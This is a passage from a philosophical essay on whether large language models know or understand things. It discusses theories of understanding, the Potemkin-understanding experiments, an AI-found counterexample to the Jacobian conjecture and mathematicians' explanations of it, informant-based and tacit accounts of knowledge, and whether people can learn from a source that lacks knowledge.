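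Evidence about a machine's internal workings can also count in its favour. Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz argue in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that networks form internal structures comparable to several kinds of human understanding, rather than only tallying which words occur together. Such evidence can also reveal weaknesses that nobody has yet tested for. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that language models can form a circuit for simple logical arguments that works regardless of subject matter, but that factual knowledge stored elsewhere in the model can override it. We would therefore expect models to make mistakes when a valid argument has an unbelievable conclusion, as people do.

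Such evidence is still hard to interpret. Millière and Buckner report that Levinstein and Herrmann tested tools meant to detect whether a model represents a statement as true, and that the tools did worse than chance on negations of the statements they had been trained on. For now, a long series of well-chosen challenges may reveal more about a model than an examination of its circuits.

A lookup table of unlimited length would pass every outward test. If taking part in giving reasons only meant producing the right replies, no discovery about the table's insides could count against it. The fallback view therefore excludes the table only if participation includes how the replies come about. Defenders of the criterion can accept this qualification, since revising a claim in the light of a reason already means that the reason caused the revision. McDowell's objection would remain, because it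 concerns what the candidate experiences, not how its replies come about.

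## Understanding and the ability to explain

Nadia knows that her library closes at eight. If a colleague tells her that this is because of the last bus, she may also know why. But she might not see how the bus affects the closing time, or be able to say whether the library could stay open later if the bus company added a bus at ten. To do both, she would need to know that the evening staff go home by bus and that nothing else, such as the cleaners' contract, requires the library to close at eight, and she would then understand the library's hours.

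The participation criterion is meant to cover knowing *that* something is so, knowing *why* it is so, and understanding a subject. Understanding a subject comes in degrees. Nobody can know something false, but a person may understand a subject while getting some of it wrong. Philosophers disagree about how much. For example, a student who pictures a gas as tiny balls that never attract each other can understand why a sealed can bursts in a fire, although real molecules do attract each other.

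### Grasping how things depend on one another

Jonathan Kvanvig, Stephen Grimm and many other philosophers hold that to understand something is to *grasp* how its parts or causes depend on one another. James Woodward's work on explanation suggests a test for this. In his view, a good explanation allows people to answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. Suppose a pendulum clock runs slow in summer because the heat lengthens its rod. For small swings, the time the pendulum takes to swing there and back is roughly

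T = 2π√(L/g)

where L is its length and g is the strength of gravity. Someone who understands why the clock is slow can say that a pendulum four times as long would take twice the time, that the clock would run much slower on the Moon, and that a heavier weight on the rod would make almost no difference. Someone who only remembers that heat slows the clock can't say any of this.

For Alison Hills, understanding why something is so means being able to follow another person's explanation, give one in your own words, and reason correctly about similar cases. Kareem Khalifa instead treats understanding as knowledge of a correct explanation, and holds that it improves as that knowledge gets closer to what scientists would know after comparing rival explanations. DuVall (2026), in *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models*, argues that language models don't meet the conditions of either account,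 or of a third by Soazig Le Bihan, and so understand nothing. Yet DuVall also argues that a model can be a credible expert in the right conditions, although a human expert who understood nothing about her own field would be very odd. On Hills's account, at least, we can test whether a model understands something, and the results might differ between models.

Understanding often arrives with a sudden feeling that everything fits, but that feeling is a poor guide, so it gives us little reason to think that a grasp is something more than these abilities. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, and then to explain how the devices worked. After trying, people lowered their ratings. If a man insisted that he grasped how pendulums work but could not answer any questions about one, or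 adjust one, nobody would have any reason to believe him.

A better argument that a grasp is something more is that someone can give the right answers without it. A clerk with a printed table of swing times could tell a customer what a longer rod would do, but not what would happen on the Moon. A bigger table would answer more questions, but it would eventually run out too. The clockmaker can answer both questions from the same few facts. If a grasp is whatever makes this possible, it is more than a list of correct answers, but what it adds is organisation, not experience. The table that could hold a conversation raised the same issue about knowledge. The participation criterion can then extend to understanding, provided it takes into account how the answers are produced.

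### Whether the criterion fits understanding better than knowledge

Explaining something is part of giving reasons, so one might expect the criterion to suit understanding better than knowledge. Animals were the main difficulty for the claim that a knower must give reasons. A plover can plausibly know that a fox is near its nest just by detecting foxes reliably, but reliable detection does not seem to be enough for understanding foxes. The pottery expert who can't say how she recognises Toltec potsherds knows that a piece is Toltec, but she doesn't understand what makes it look Toltec.

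Luck also seems less of a threat to understanding than to knowledge. Gettier's Smith gave good reasons for a true belief and still lacked knowledge. Suppose a student picks the one accurate book from a shelf of unreliable histories and learns from it why an empire collapsed. Some philosophers doubt that she knows what she has read, since she could easily have picked an unreliable book. But she can explain the collapse, answer questions about it and say what might have prevented it. Kvanvig used a similar case to argue that someone in her position still has understanding. Others think this kind of luck rules out understanding too.

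People can also understand things they can't explain. A mechanic may hear that an engine is running badly, adjust the right valve, and know what to do differently with another engine, yet be unable to put any of it into words. She shows through her work that she knows what would happen if things were different. A stroke can take away an engineer's speech but leave his understanding of pumps intact. Explaining well requires vocabulary and a sense of what the listener already knows, and someone can lack these without understanding the subject any less.

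Some people can also explain things they don't understand. In a well-known and probably invented story, the physicist Max Planck's chauffeur has heard Planck's lecture so often that he gives it himself, perfectly, while Planck sits in the audience posing as the chauffeur. When a professor asks a difficult question, the chauffeur can't answer it, so he says it is easy enough for his chauffeur and passes it to Planck.

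The criterion handles the case of the chauffeur, because he fails as soon as someone challenges him. The mechanic is a harder case. A defender would have to count her adjustments as responses to reasons, or limit the criterion to understanding that people put into words. The second option seems better. It narrows the claim, but the narrower claim is strongest in subjects such as mathematics, where much of what there is to understand consists of reasons.

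### Defining a concept and using it

The chauffeur's problem is a familiar worry about language models. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can use the concepts they define. They first ask why exams work for people. A person who wrongly thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will define it wrongly and write haikus that are all wrong in the same way. People misunderstand concepts in fairly few ways, so a correct definition is good evidence that a person has the concept. But if a model can go wrong in ways that no person does, its correct definitions are much weaker evidence that it has the concept.

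The researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models got 94.2% of the definitions right. The researchers then gave them tasks that required using the same concepts. These are the results for concepts that a model had defined correctly:

| Task | Example | Wrong answers, all models | Lowest and highest rate for one model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
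| Classify | Say whether two words form a slant rhyme | About 27% | About 23% and 33% |
| Generate | Invent a game in which a given player has a strictly dominant strategy | 40% | 23% and 62% |
| Edit | Complete a haiku that has a part missing | 40% | 29% and 52% |

Guessing would give 50% wrong answers on the first task. (The paper itself reports a rate of 0.55 for this task, because it doubles the figure so that 1 corresponds to guessing.)

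In one case GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, then completed a verse with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it correctly answered that the word didn't rhyme. The researchers also had models produce examples of concepts and then judge those examples in a separate query. GPT-4o's judgements contradicted its earlier output about 32% of the time, and those of OpenAI's o3-mini did so less than 2% of the time.

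If a student made GPT-4o's mistake with the verse once, her teacher would blame haste, but if she did the same with one concept after another, he would suspect that she had memorised the definitions. Mancoridis and colleagues go further and say that no human would give GPT-4o's combination of answers, which seems too strong. Physics teachers often meet students who can state that two colliding bodies push on each other equally hard, and who then say that a lorry pushes harder on a car than the car does on the lorry. The researchers support their comparison with examples of mistakes that people who understood the concept would not make, but they did not set people the same tasks.

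Failing a task doesn't always show that a concept is missing either, because something unrelated to the ability being tested can get in the way, as Millière and Buckner point out. Models process text as tokens, not sounds, which might explain some mistakes about rhymes and syllables, though not mistakes in game theory. GPT-4o also recognised its mistake when asked, as a participant in the exchange of reasons should. But if having a concept means mastering what follows from it and what supports it, as Brandom holds, a model that defines a concept well but can't apply it has at most part of the concept.

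All seven models date from 2024 or early 2025, so these rates are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. Mathematicians now use models on problems whose solutions aren't in any textbook, which requires applying concepts, not just defining them. But people tend to publish the successes, so the published cases don't show how often models fail.

### A formula that anyone can check

One of these successes shows the difference between knowing that something is true and understanding why. On 19 July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a formula that disproves the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open since 1939. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, he thanked the mathematician Akhil Mathew for suggesting the problem and Anthropic's model Fable for working on it.

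The conjecture is about polynomial maps, which take the coordinates of a point and compute new ones by adding and multiplying. For example, one map sends (x, y) to (x, y + x²). It has a polynomial inverse, because subtracting x² from the second coordinate recovers the original point. The *Jacobian determinant* of a map measures how much the map stretches or shrinks a small region around each point. If it isn't zero at a point, the map sends nearby points to different places. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the map has a polynomial inverse, so no two points, however far apart, land in the same place.

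Alpöge's map sends (x, y, z) to the point with these coordinates:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, yet the map has no inverse because it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). A schoolchild could check the three points. For the second, the last coordinate of the image is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. Checking the determinant takes longer but is still routine. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) describes a version that a computer had checked by 20 July.

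Anyone who does these sums knows that the conjecture is false and has an excellent reason to believe so. But doing the sums doesn't show why such a map exists. Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, writes that the formula looks like "a massive miracle". The determinant of a map of this degree could have 1,329 coefficients besides the constant term, and all of them have to be zero. A polynomial of degree seven in three variables has 120 coefficients, so the map's three coordinates together would have only 360 to adjust. Tao concludes that nobody was likely to find the map by brute force.

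### What it took to explain the formula

Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, published his post two days after the announcement. His explanation starts with multiplying polynomials. The cubic (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3) can be written as a linear polynomial times a quadratic one in three ways, since any of the three factors can be the linear one. Multiplication therefore typically sends three different pairs to the same cubic, which is why Alpöge's map sends three points to the same point.

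Tao next has to make sure that nearby pairs have different products. Doubling the linear polynomial and halving the quadratic leaves their product unchanged, so he removes this freedom with an extra condition. If the linear polynomial is a(t − α) and the quadratic is c(t − β)(t − γ), he requires that

a²c(α − β)(α − γ) = 1

The quantity on the left, called the *resultant*, is zero if the two polynomials share a root. Keeping it at 1 therefore means α cannot equal β or γ. A small enough change to the cubic moves its roots only slightly, so it remains clear which root came from the linear polynomial. Two different pairs can have the same product only if they are some distance apart, so the map can be invertible near every point without being invertible as a whole.

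But the pairs that satisfy this condition form a four-dimensional space that is not equivalent to ordinary space, and the conjecture is only about ordinary space. Tao therefore takes a three-dimensional slice. There are essentially three kinds, and only one is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. Choosing suitable coordinates on that slice gives Alpöge's formula. Tao shows by calculation that the slice works, but says he has no "completely satisfactory geometric explanation" of why.

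Someone who follows this can answer questions that checking the sums leaves open, such as why three points collide rather than two, and whether another kind of slice would have worked. The answers are incomplete, because even Tao could only calculate at the last step. In August, van Dobben de Bruyn (2026) proved a general theorem about when removing certain surfaces from a larger space leaves ordinary space (*Divisors in projective bundles over the projective line*). The theorem explains, without choosing coordinates, why one slice works and the others fail. He notes that many online explanations don't address why the others fail.

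David Speyer gives a different explanation, using the tangent lines of a curve. Two tangents to a parabola pass through any point outside it, and three tangents to Speyer's curve pass through a typical point of the plane. Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, shows how changing the ingredients produces further counterexamples, including maps in four and five dimensions that don't come from the original map. This is a demanding version of Woodward's test, because whoever passes it can both say what happens when things are different and produce the results. The conjecture remains open in two dimensions.

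Other attempts explain less. In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen complain that the AI gave no explanation for its answer. They explain why the formula contains the combinations of x, y and z that it does, but describe explaining the coefficients as an open problem. Tao's derivation also produces the coefficients, once the coordinates are chosen.

The machine found the formula, and AI also helped people explain it. Tao began from an earlier geometric explanation, which van Dobben de Bruyn credits to Andy Jiang, who found it using AI and posted it a day after the announcement. Tao discussed the problem with a chatbot and had it confirm several calculations. Gao credits Claude Fable 5 with help in the proofs and in writing the paper. Van Dobben de Bruyn used no AI.

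An explanation also has to suit its audience. Tao wrote his partly for himself, as an exercise, and used as little algebraic geometry as he could because his background is in analysis. Van Dobben de Bruyn's explanation would probably satisfy a geometer more but wouldn't help most other readers. This supports the idea that explaining is something people do for one another, and that the listener's questions determine what still needs to be explained.

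None of this settles whether Fable understood its own counterexample. Tao's count suggests that it exploited some structure in the problem, since blind search would almost certainly have failed. But a system can exploit a structure without being able to say what it is, as the pottery expert does. The announcement gave a formula without an explanation, but this is weak evidence that the model didn't understand it, because Alpöge wrote the announcement. Asking a newer model to explain the formula would not help much, since Tao's post may well be in its training data and the model could be in the chauffeur's position. Asking about something that nobody has explained yet would be more informative, such as exactly how many points collide at each place in four of the new maps, which Gao leaves open.

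## Other grounds for attributing knowledge

Mathematicians could use Fable's formula without deciding whether Fable understood it, because they could check the sums. But people usually can't check what others tell them, so they have to decide whom to believe. In *Knowledge and the State of Nature*, the philosopher Edward Craig (1990) argues that people have a concept of knowledge because it helps them make this decision. If he is right, a knower is someone worth asking, whether or not they are good at defending their answers.

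### Good informants

Craig starts from what the concept of knowledge does for people, not from conditions that fit their intuitions about cases. He imagines a small community whose members talk, cooperate, and differ in what they are able to find out. Suppose a woman there needs to find out whether a tiger is coming. She can't see over the long grass, so she has to pick someone to ask. Kusch and McKenna, in *The Genealogical Method in Epistemology*, set out what she would want. A good informant about the tiger should:

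- be as likely to be right as her needs require
- be honest
- be able to get her to believe the answer
- be within reach at that moment
- speak in a way that she understands
- have some feature she can detect that goes with being right, such as a seat at the top of a tree

The concept can still be useful when one of these conditions is missing, so they are not necessary and sufficient. They also don't amount to our concept of knowledge, because they depend on what one person needs at one time. Craig thinks the villagers would broaden the concept once they began to recommend informants to one another. Someone who recommends an informant can't foresee how much will depend on the answer, so she sets the standard high to avoid blame. When the villagers act as a group, they need only one member to have the information, and it doesn't matter if some of the others can't reach him. They end up with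 the idea of someone who is very likely to be right whatever the inquirer's circumstances, which is roughly our idea of a knower. Craig doesn't mean the story as history, since people who ask strangers for directions are still in much the same position as the woman in the grass.

One objection is that a spy who will never tell anyone what she saw still knows it. MacBain (2004), in *Epistemic Analysis and the Possibility of Good Informants*, replies that a knower *should* pass information on, even if she doesn't. This is odd, because the spy may have promised not to. Craig has a better answer, which Kusch and McKenna endorse: a concept that arose to meet a need doesn't have to meet it every time someone applies the concept. Jonathan Dancy objected to making recognisability a condition of knowledge. Patients want a doctor they can recognise as a doctor, but someone can be a doctor without being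 recognisable as one.

Reasons play a small part in this account. If the man in the tree can explain how he knows about the tiger, the woman has more evidence that he is a good informant, but his position in the tree might have been enough evidence by itself. The account therefore fits the evidential reading of the participation criterion.

Michael Williams gives accountability a larger role. According to Kusch and McKenna, he argues that the villagers could get the information they need without a word for knowledge, and would need the word only once they had an institution for marking "accountability, due diligence and liability to sanction". Other philosophers think the word's main function is to signal that an inquiry can stop. Kusch and McKenna allow that the concept may have several functions. If so, people may attribute knowledge on different grounds in different cases, and accountability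 could matter when they say that a surgeon knows something but not when they say it of a dog.

### Which side a chatbot falls on

Craig ties knowledge to *informants* and not to mere *sources of information*. A colleague who comes in with a dripping umbrella is a source of information, as a puddle would be, because Nadia can tell from the umbrella that it is raining. He is an informant if he tells her that it is raining.

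The distinction matters when someone is reliable but lacks a belief. Brandom lets colleagues say that the pottery expert already knew a piece was Toltec before her tests confirmed it, although she may not yet have believed it. For Craig, a person without the belief is only a potential source and doesn't know. On his view, a chatbot without beliefs wouldn't know either, however good its answers were.

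An informant is also a "co-operating member of our species", in Craig's phrase (quoted by MacBain), who understands why someone is asking. If a visitor with a heavy bag of books asks Nadia when the library closes, she may add that he can leave them in the box by the door. Taken literally, the phrase excludes every chatbot, but the reason behind it has to do with cooperation, and a chatbot can often work out what a user is trying to do. If the visitor mentions the books, the chatbot can tell him about the box too.

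*The Inconsistency Critique* (Petruzella 2026) argues that most people already treat chatbots as informants. They challenge a chatbot's answers, accept its corrections as corrections, and get annoyed when it is evasive, whereas nobody argues with a thermometer. Petruzella objects that people then abandon this treatment when a chatbot talks about its own inner states. One reply is that they were only ever acting *as if* it were an informant. Petruzella answers that we should then ask why they keep up the pretence. But an easy explanation is that typing "that's not right, there's a notice on the door" is a good way to get a better answer, whether or not anyone is there to be corrected.

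Almotahari, besides comparing chatbots to animals that give alarm calls, considers whether they are like reliable clocks, which are indicators and not informants.

A chatbot does well on several of the villagers' requirements. It is available at any hour, it answers in the user's language, and people readily believe it. It does less well on the last requirement, a detectable sign of being right. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus (2025) surveys how people decide whether to believe more familiar sources and argues that chatbots present a new difficulty. Part of the difficulty may be that a fluent, detailed answer from a person is some evidence of knowledge, since few people could invent one on the spot. A chatbot can be just as fluent when it is wrong. This makes it a poor informant for anyone who can't tell when to trust it. But if Dancy is right about doctors, this doesn't show that the chatbot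 lacks knowledge.

It is questionable whether knowledge should be restricted to informants. The villagers would have good reason to single out a dog that barks at tigers but not at deer. Hanson (2010) contrasts Kornblith, who stresses the continuity between human and animal knowledge, with Craig, who stresses inquiry and sharing information. Since nobody can ask the dog how far away the tiger is, the villagers might want a special word for those they can ask. That would explain why they had two words, but not why it would be a mistake to say that the dog knows.

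### Knowledge through predicting words

The philosopher L. A. Paul starts from what language models do rather than from informants. In 2024 she and the cognitive scientist Ilker Yildirim proposed that models have "instrumental knowledge", and possibly some of the "worldly" knowledge that people have. In Paul's 2026 account, instrumental knowledge has three parts, which match those of justified true belief. The proposition is true, a state that guides the system's successful use of next-word generation takes the place of an ordinary belief, and the reliability of that state justifies it.

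Suppose someone asks a model when Nadia's library closes, and it answers "eight". Someone then asks whether anyone can borrow a book there at nine, and it answers "no". If the library does close at eight, and a reliable state guides both answers, the model has instrumental knowledge of the closing time. It doesn't have to recognise a challenge, give a reason or withdraw anything.

Paul's account doesn't require answerability, but it classifies knowers by how they are built. If Nadia and a machine gave the same answers and defended them equally well, only the machine would have *instrumental* knowledge, because Nadia presumably doesn't produce her answers by generating the next word. Someone who accepts the independence thesis could regard this as harmless. One person can know that it is raining by looking and another by listening, and nobody concludes that they are different sorts of knower.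 The classification conflicts with the thesis only if instrumental knowledge is a lesser kind. Yildirim and Paul suggest that instrumental knowledge might come closer to worldly knowledge if a model's grasp of its tasks reflects the things and processes the tasks are about.

Goddu, Noë and Thompson, in *LLMs don't know anything*, reject both kinds. They object first that models are tools: "The map does not know the way home". The knowledge belongs to the people who make and use the map. However, something can serve other people's purposes and still know things. A guide dog works for its owner and may well know the way home. Who had the knowledge is also less clear with a chatbot than with a map. A surveyor found out where the road went, but a chatbot can give a library's closing time that neither its developer nor its user may have known.

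Goddu and colleagues also object that prediction can't provide an understanding of causes. Someone who sees green, yellow and red light appear in turn on a wall can predict the next colour without knowing that a traffic light outside produces the pattern, or what would change it. Goddu and colleagues think that human beings get the idea of making something happen from their own and other people's actions. This is plausible for someone who sees only the wall, but a model's training texts also describe traffic lights and what happens when one breaks. People learn about most causes in the same way, since few have tested what penicillin does. Goddu and colleagues could reply that people who read about causes already understand what it is to make something happen. That reply is weaker against models that write a program, run it and change it when it fails, because such models receive information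 about the effects of their own output.

### Tacit knowledge

Céline Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, looks for knowledge in the causal structure of a model. She adapts a 1990 idea from the philosopher Martin Davies. On his account, a system has *explicit* knowledge of a rule if it retrieves a stored statement of the rule and acts on it. A system merely *conforms* to a rule if its behaviour fits the rule. This requirement is weak, because a network that sorts photographs of cats and dogs might fit both "pointy ears mean cat" and "slit pupils mean cat". *Tacit* knowledge is in between. The system contains no statement of the rule that an observer could read off, but a structure corresponding to the rule causes its behaviour.

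Budding explains Davies's three conditions with a small network that completes sentences about tourist sights with "Paris" or "Berlin":

1. **Semantic description.** The network's inputs and outputs must represent something, as sentences about the Eiffel Tower do.
2. **Causal systematicity.** A single mechanism must lie behind all the answers that depend on the same fact. If the network has memorised each sentence about the Eiffel Tower separately, it fails.
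3. **Syntactic structure.** Inputs with the same meaning must share some feature that brings them to the same mechanism.

Davies thought that typical neural networks fail the third condition. Such a network represents "coffee" with a pattern of activity that differs slightly between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so the two inputs share no single feature. Budding replies that the inputs don't need to share an identical feature. A language model represents words with similar meanings as vectors that are close together, and this can be enough for it to process them in the same way.

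Her evidence for the second condition comes from experiments by Meng and colleagues on GPT-J, an early language model. They disrupted the model's activity until it answered a factual question wrongly, then restored the activity piece by piece to see which parts brought the right answer back. They then altered weights in that region so that the model put the Eiffel Tower in a different city. Its answers to paraphrases usually changed too, while its answers about other things mostly stayed the same. After an edit that moved the tower to Berlin, the model described passing the Brandenburg Gate on the way there. If the network had stored each answer separately, only the edited answer would have changed.

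Budding calls this evidence preliminary. Some edits didn't spread to paraphrases, and some affected unrelated answers. Hase and colleagues later found that edits in other places worked about as well, so the first step may not reliably show where the model stores a fact.

An account of this kind conflicts with independence from organisation, but it conflicts less with the participation criterion than it first seems to. The enormous table of stored conversations failed as a reason-giver because it had no such common mechanism, so a reason-giver may need tacit knowledge.

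Tacit knowledge in Davies's sense also isn't quite knowledge. After a model is edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, a common mechanism leads it to output that the tower is there, and it meets Davies's three conditions as well as before. But this can't be knowledge, because the tower isn't in Rome. Davies's conditions therefore describe something more like belief. A theory of knowledge would also have to require truth and a good connection with the truth. Budding leaves open whether tacit knowledge justifies attributing any stronger kind of knowledge.

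### What specialists accept

Philosophers and computer scientists do not agree on what such a theory should add. In their 2024 survey, Fierro and colleagues also asked people how far they agreed with five definitions of knowledge, on a scale from 1 to 5. The table counts 1 and 2 as disagreement and 4 and 5 as agreement:

| To know something is to... | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
| --- | --- | --- |
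| Have a true belief | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| Have a justified true belief | 47% agreed, 34% disagreed | 57% agreed |
| Be in a basic state that nobody can analyse into belief and other parts | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
| Reach a true belief through intellectual virtue | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| Have a belief that helps one make correct predictions | 60% disagreed | 31% agreed, 36% disagreed |

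The differences between the professions are easy to overstate. About 53 of the respondents were philosophers and 38 computer scientists, so even with random samples the percentages could be off by around 15 points. Fierro and colleagues also admit that the word "useful" in their wording of the last definition may have put people off.

The definition based on intellectual virtue did best overall. It requires the believer to reach the truth *because of* an honest effort to reach it. In an example from the philosopher Linda Zagzebski, a careful judge convicts the wrong man on fabricated evidence, but someone secretly swaps the prisoners, so the judge sentences the real killer. The right man goes to prison, but not because of the judge's care. This definition is also the hardest to apply to a language model, because we would have to find out whether the model arrived at its answer only because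 it was aiming at the truth. Fierro and colleagues suggest tracing an answer to reliable training data, or learning to tell from a model's internal activity whether it is recalling a fact or guessing.

None of the five definitions includes answering for a claim, so the survey doesn't show how many specialists would accept the participation criterion. Another question, whether knowledge should be defined differently for humans and non-humans, is closer to the independence thesis. Among the philosophers, 33% said yes and 30% said no. Among the computer scientists, 44% said yes and 34% said no. Anyone who wants two definitions presumably thinks knowledge depends on more than how well a candidate gives and assesses reasons.

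The respondents' views about definitions should outlast their opinions of 2024 models, but new models could change those views too. A philosopher who found that a model met her definition of knowledge might decide that the model knows things, or that her definition was too easy to meet.

### Four candidates compared

The accounts give different verdicts on a dog that finds a lost ball, an oven thermometer, a bank that has discovered a fraud, and a language model that correctly says where the Eiffel Tower is:

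| Account | Dog | Thermometer | Company | Language model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reliably produced true belief | Yes, if it has beliefs | No | Yes, if groups have beliefs | Yes, if it has beliefs and is reliable on the subject |
| Good informant | No, only a source | No, only a source | Yes, through its staff | Disputed |
| Instrumental knowledge | No | No | No, unless it runs a model | Yes, where it is reliable |
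| Tacit knowledge | Probably, if one memory guides its searching | Hard to exclude | Yes, if staff answer from a shared record | Probably, for some facts |
| Intellectual virtue | Doubtful | No | Yes, if its procedures aim at the truth | Nobody has a settled test |
| Participation criterion | Does not meet it | Does not meet it | Meets it, through its staff | Disputed |

The thermometer is a problem only for the account of tacit knowledge. Its readings represent temperatures, and the same expanding metal produces all of them, so it seems to meet Davies's conditions trivially. One could exclude it by requiring the mechanism to guide many kinds of behaviour, as the dog's memory guides where it sniffs, digs and waits.

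The row for instrumental knowledge shows a drawback of defining a kind of knowledge by the way one sort of system works. The language model clearly qualifies, but the definition provides no basis for judging whether the model's position is better or worse than the dog's. Reliability allows that comparison, although the result depends on whether each of them has beliefs.

Under the participation criterion, neither a dog nor a thermometer has knowledge, because neither gives or assesses reasons. Anyone who thinks the dog is a better candidate for knowledge needs one of the other accounts to explain why.

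### Learning from something that does not know

Even if the language model doesn't know where the Eiffel Tower is, a tourist might find out from it. Baggio has asked whether a source can give others knowledge it doesn't have itself. On a common view of testimony it can't, because someone who takes a speaker's word can come to know only what the speaker knows.

Jennifer Lackey's example of a schoolteacher counts against this view. For religious reasons the teacher doesn't believe that human beings evolved, but she thinks it is her duty to teach what the evidence supports, and she teaches it well. Her pupils believe her and seem to come to know that human beings evolved, although she doesn't know it herself, because she doesn't believe it. On a rival view, modelled on Dretske's account of perception, the pupils know because the teacher's statement carries the information, which roughly means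 that she wouldn't have made it if it were false. A statement from a reliable chatbot could carry information in the same way.

*The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) takes a stricter position. It accepts that chatbots increasingly meet reliabilist standards for knowledge, but holds that they fail internalist standards, and that knowledge can't be passed on without meeting those. The teacher is no counterexample, since she has excellent grounds for what she teaches even though she doesn't believe it. But the listener could have the grounds instead. A cook who has tested a thermometer in boiling water has good reason to trust it, and she can learn from it that the oven is at 200 degrees, even though the thermometer has no grounds for anything and nobody knew the temperature before she looked.

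The teacher's pupils depend on scientists who did know that human beings evolved. What chatbots say often comes from people who knew it too, but nobody knew that the Jacobian conjecture was false before Fable produced its formula. If a reader had relied on Fable's good record with similar problems instead of checking the formula by calculation, Fable would have been more like the cook's thermometer than like the teacher.

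So people can learn something from a source that doesn't know it, though they may then have no one to whom they can refer a challenge, as in the testimony gap. The amount people learn from chatbots is therefore weak evidence that chatbots know things, and someone who denies that chatbots know anything can still accept that Priya could learn from one when her library closes.
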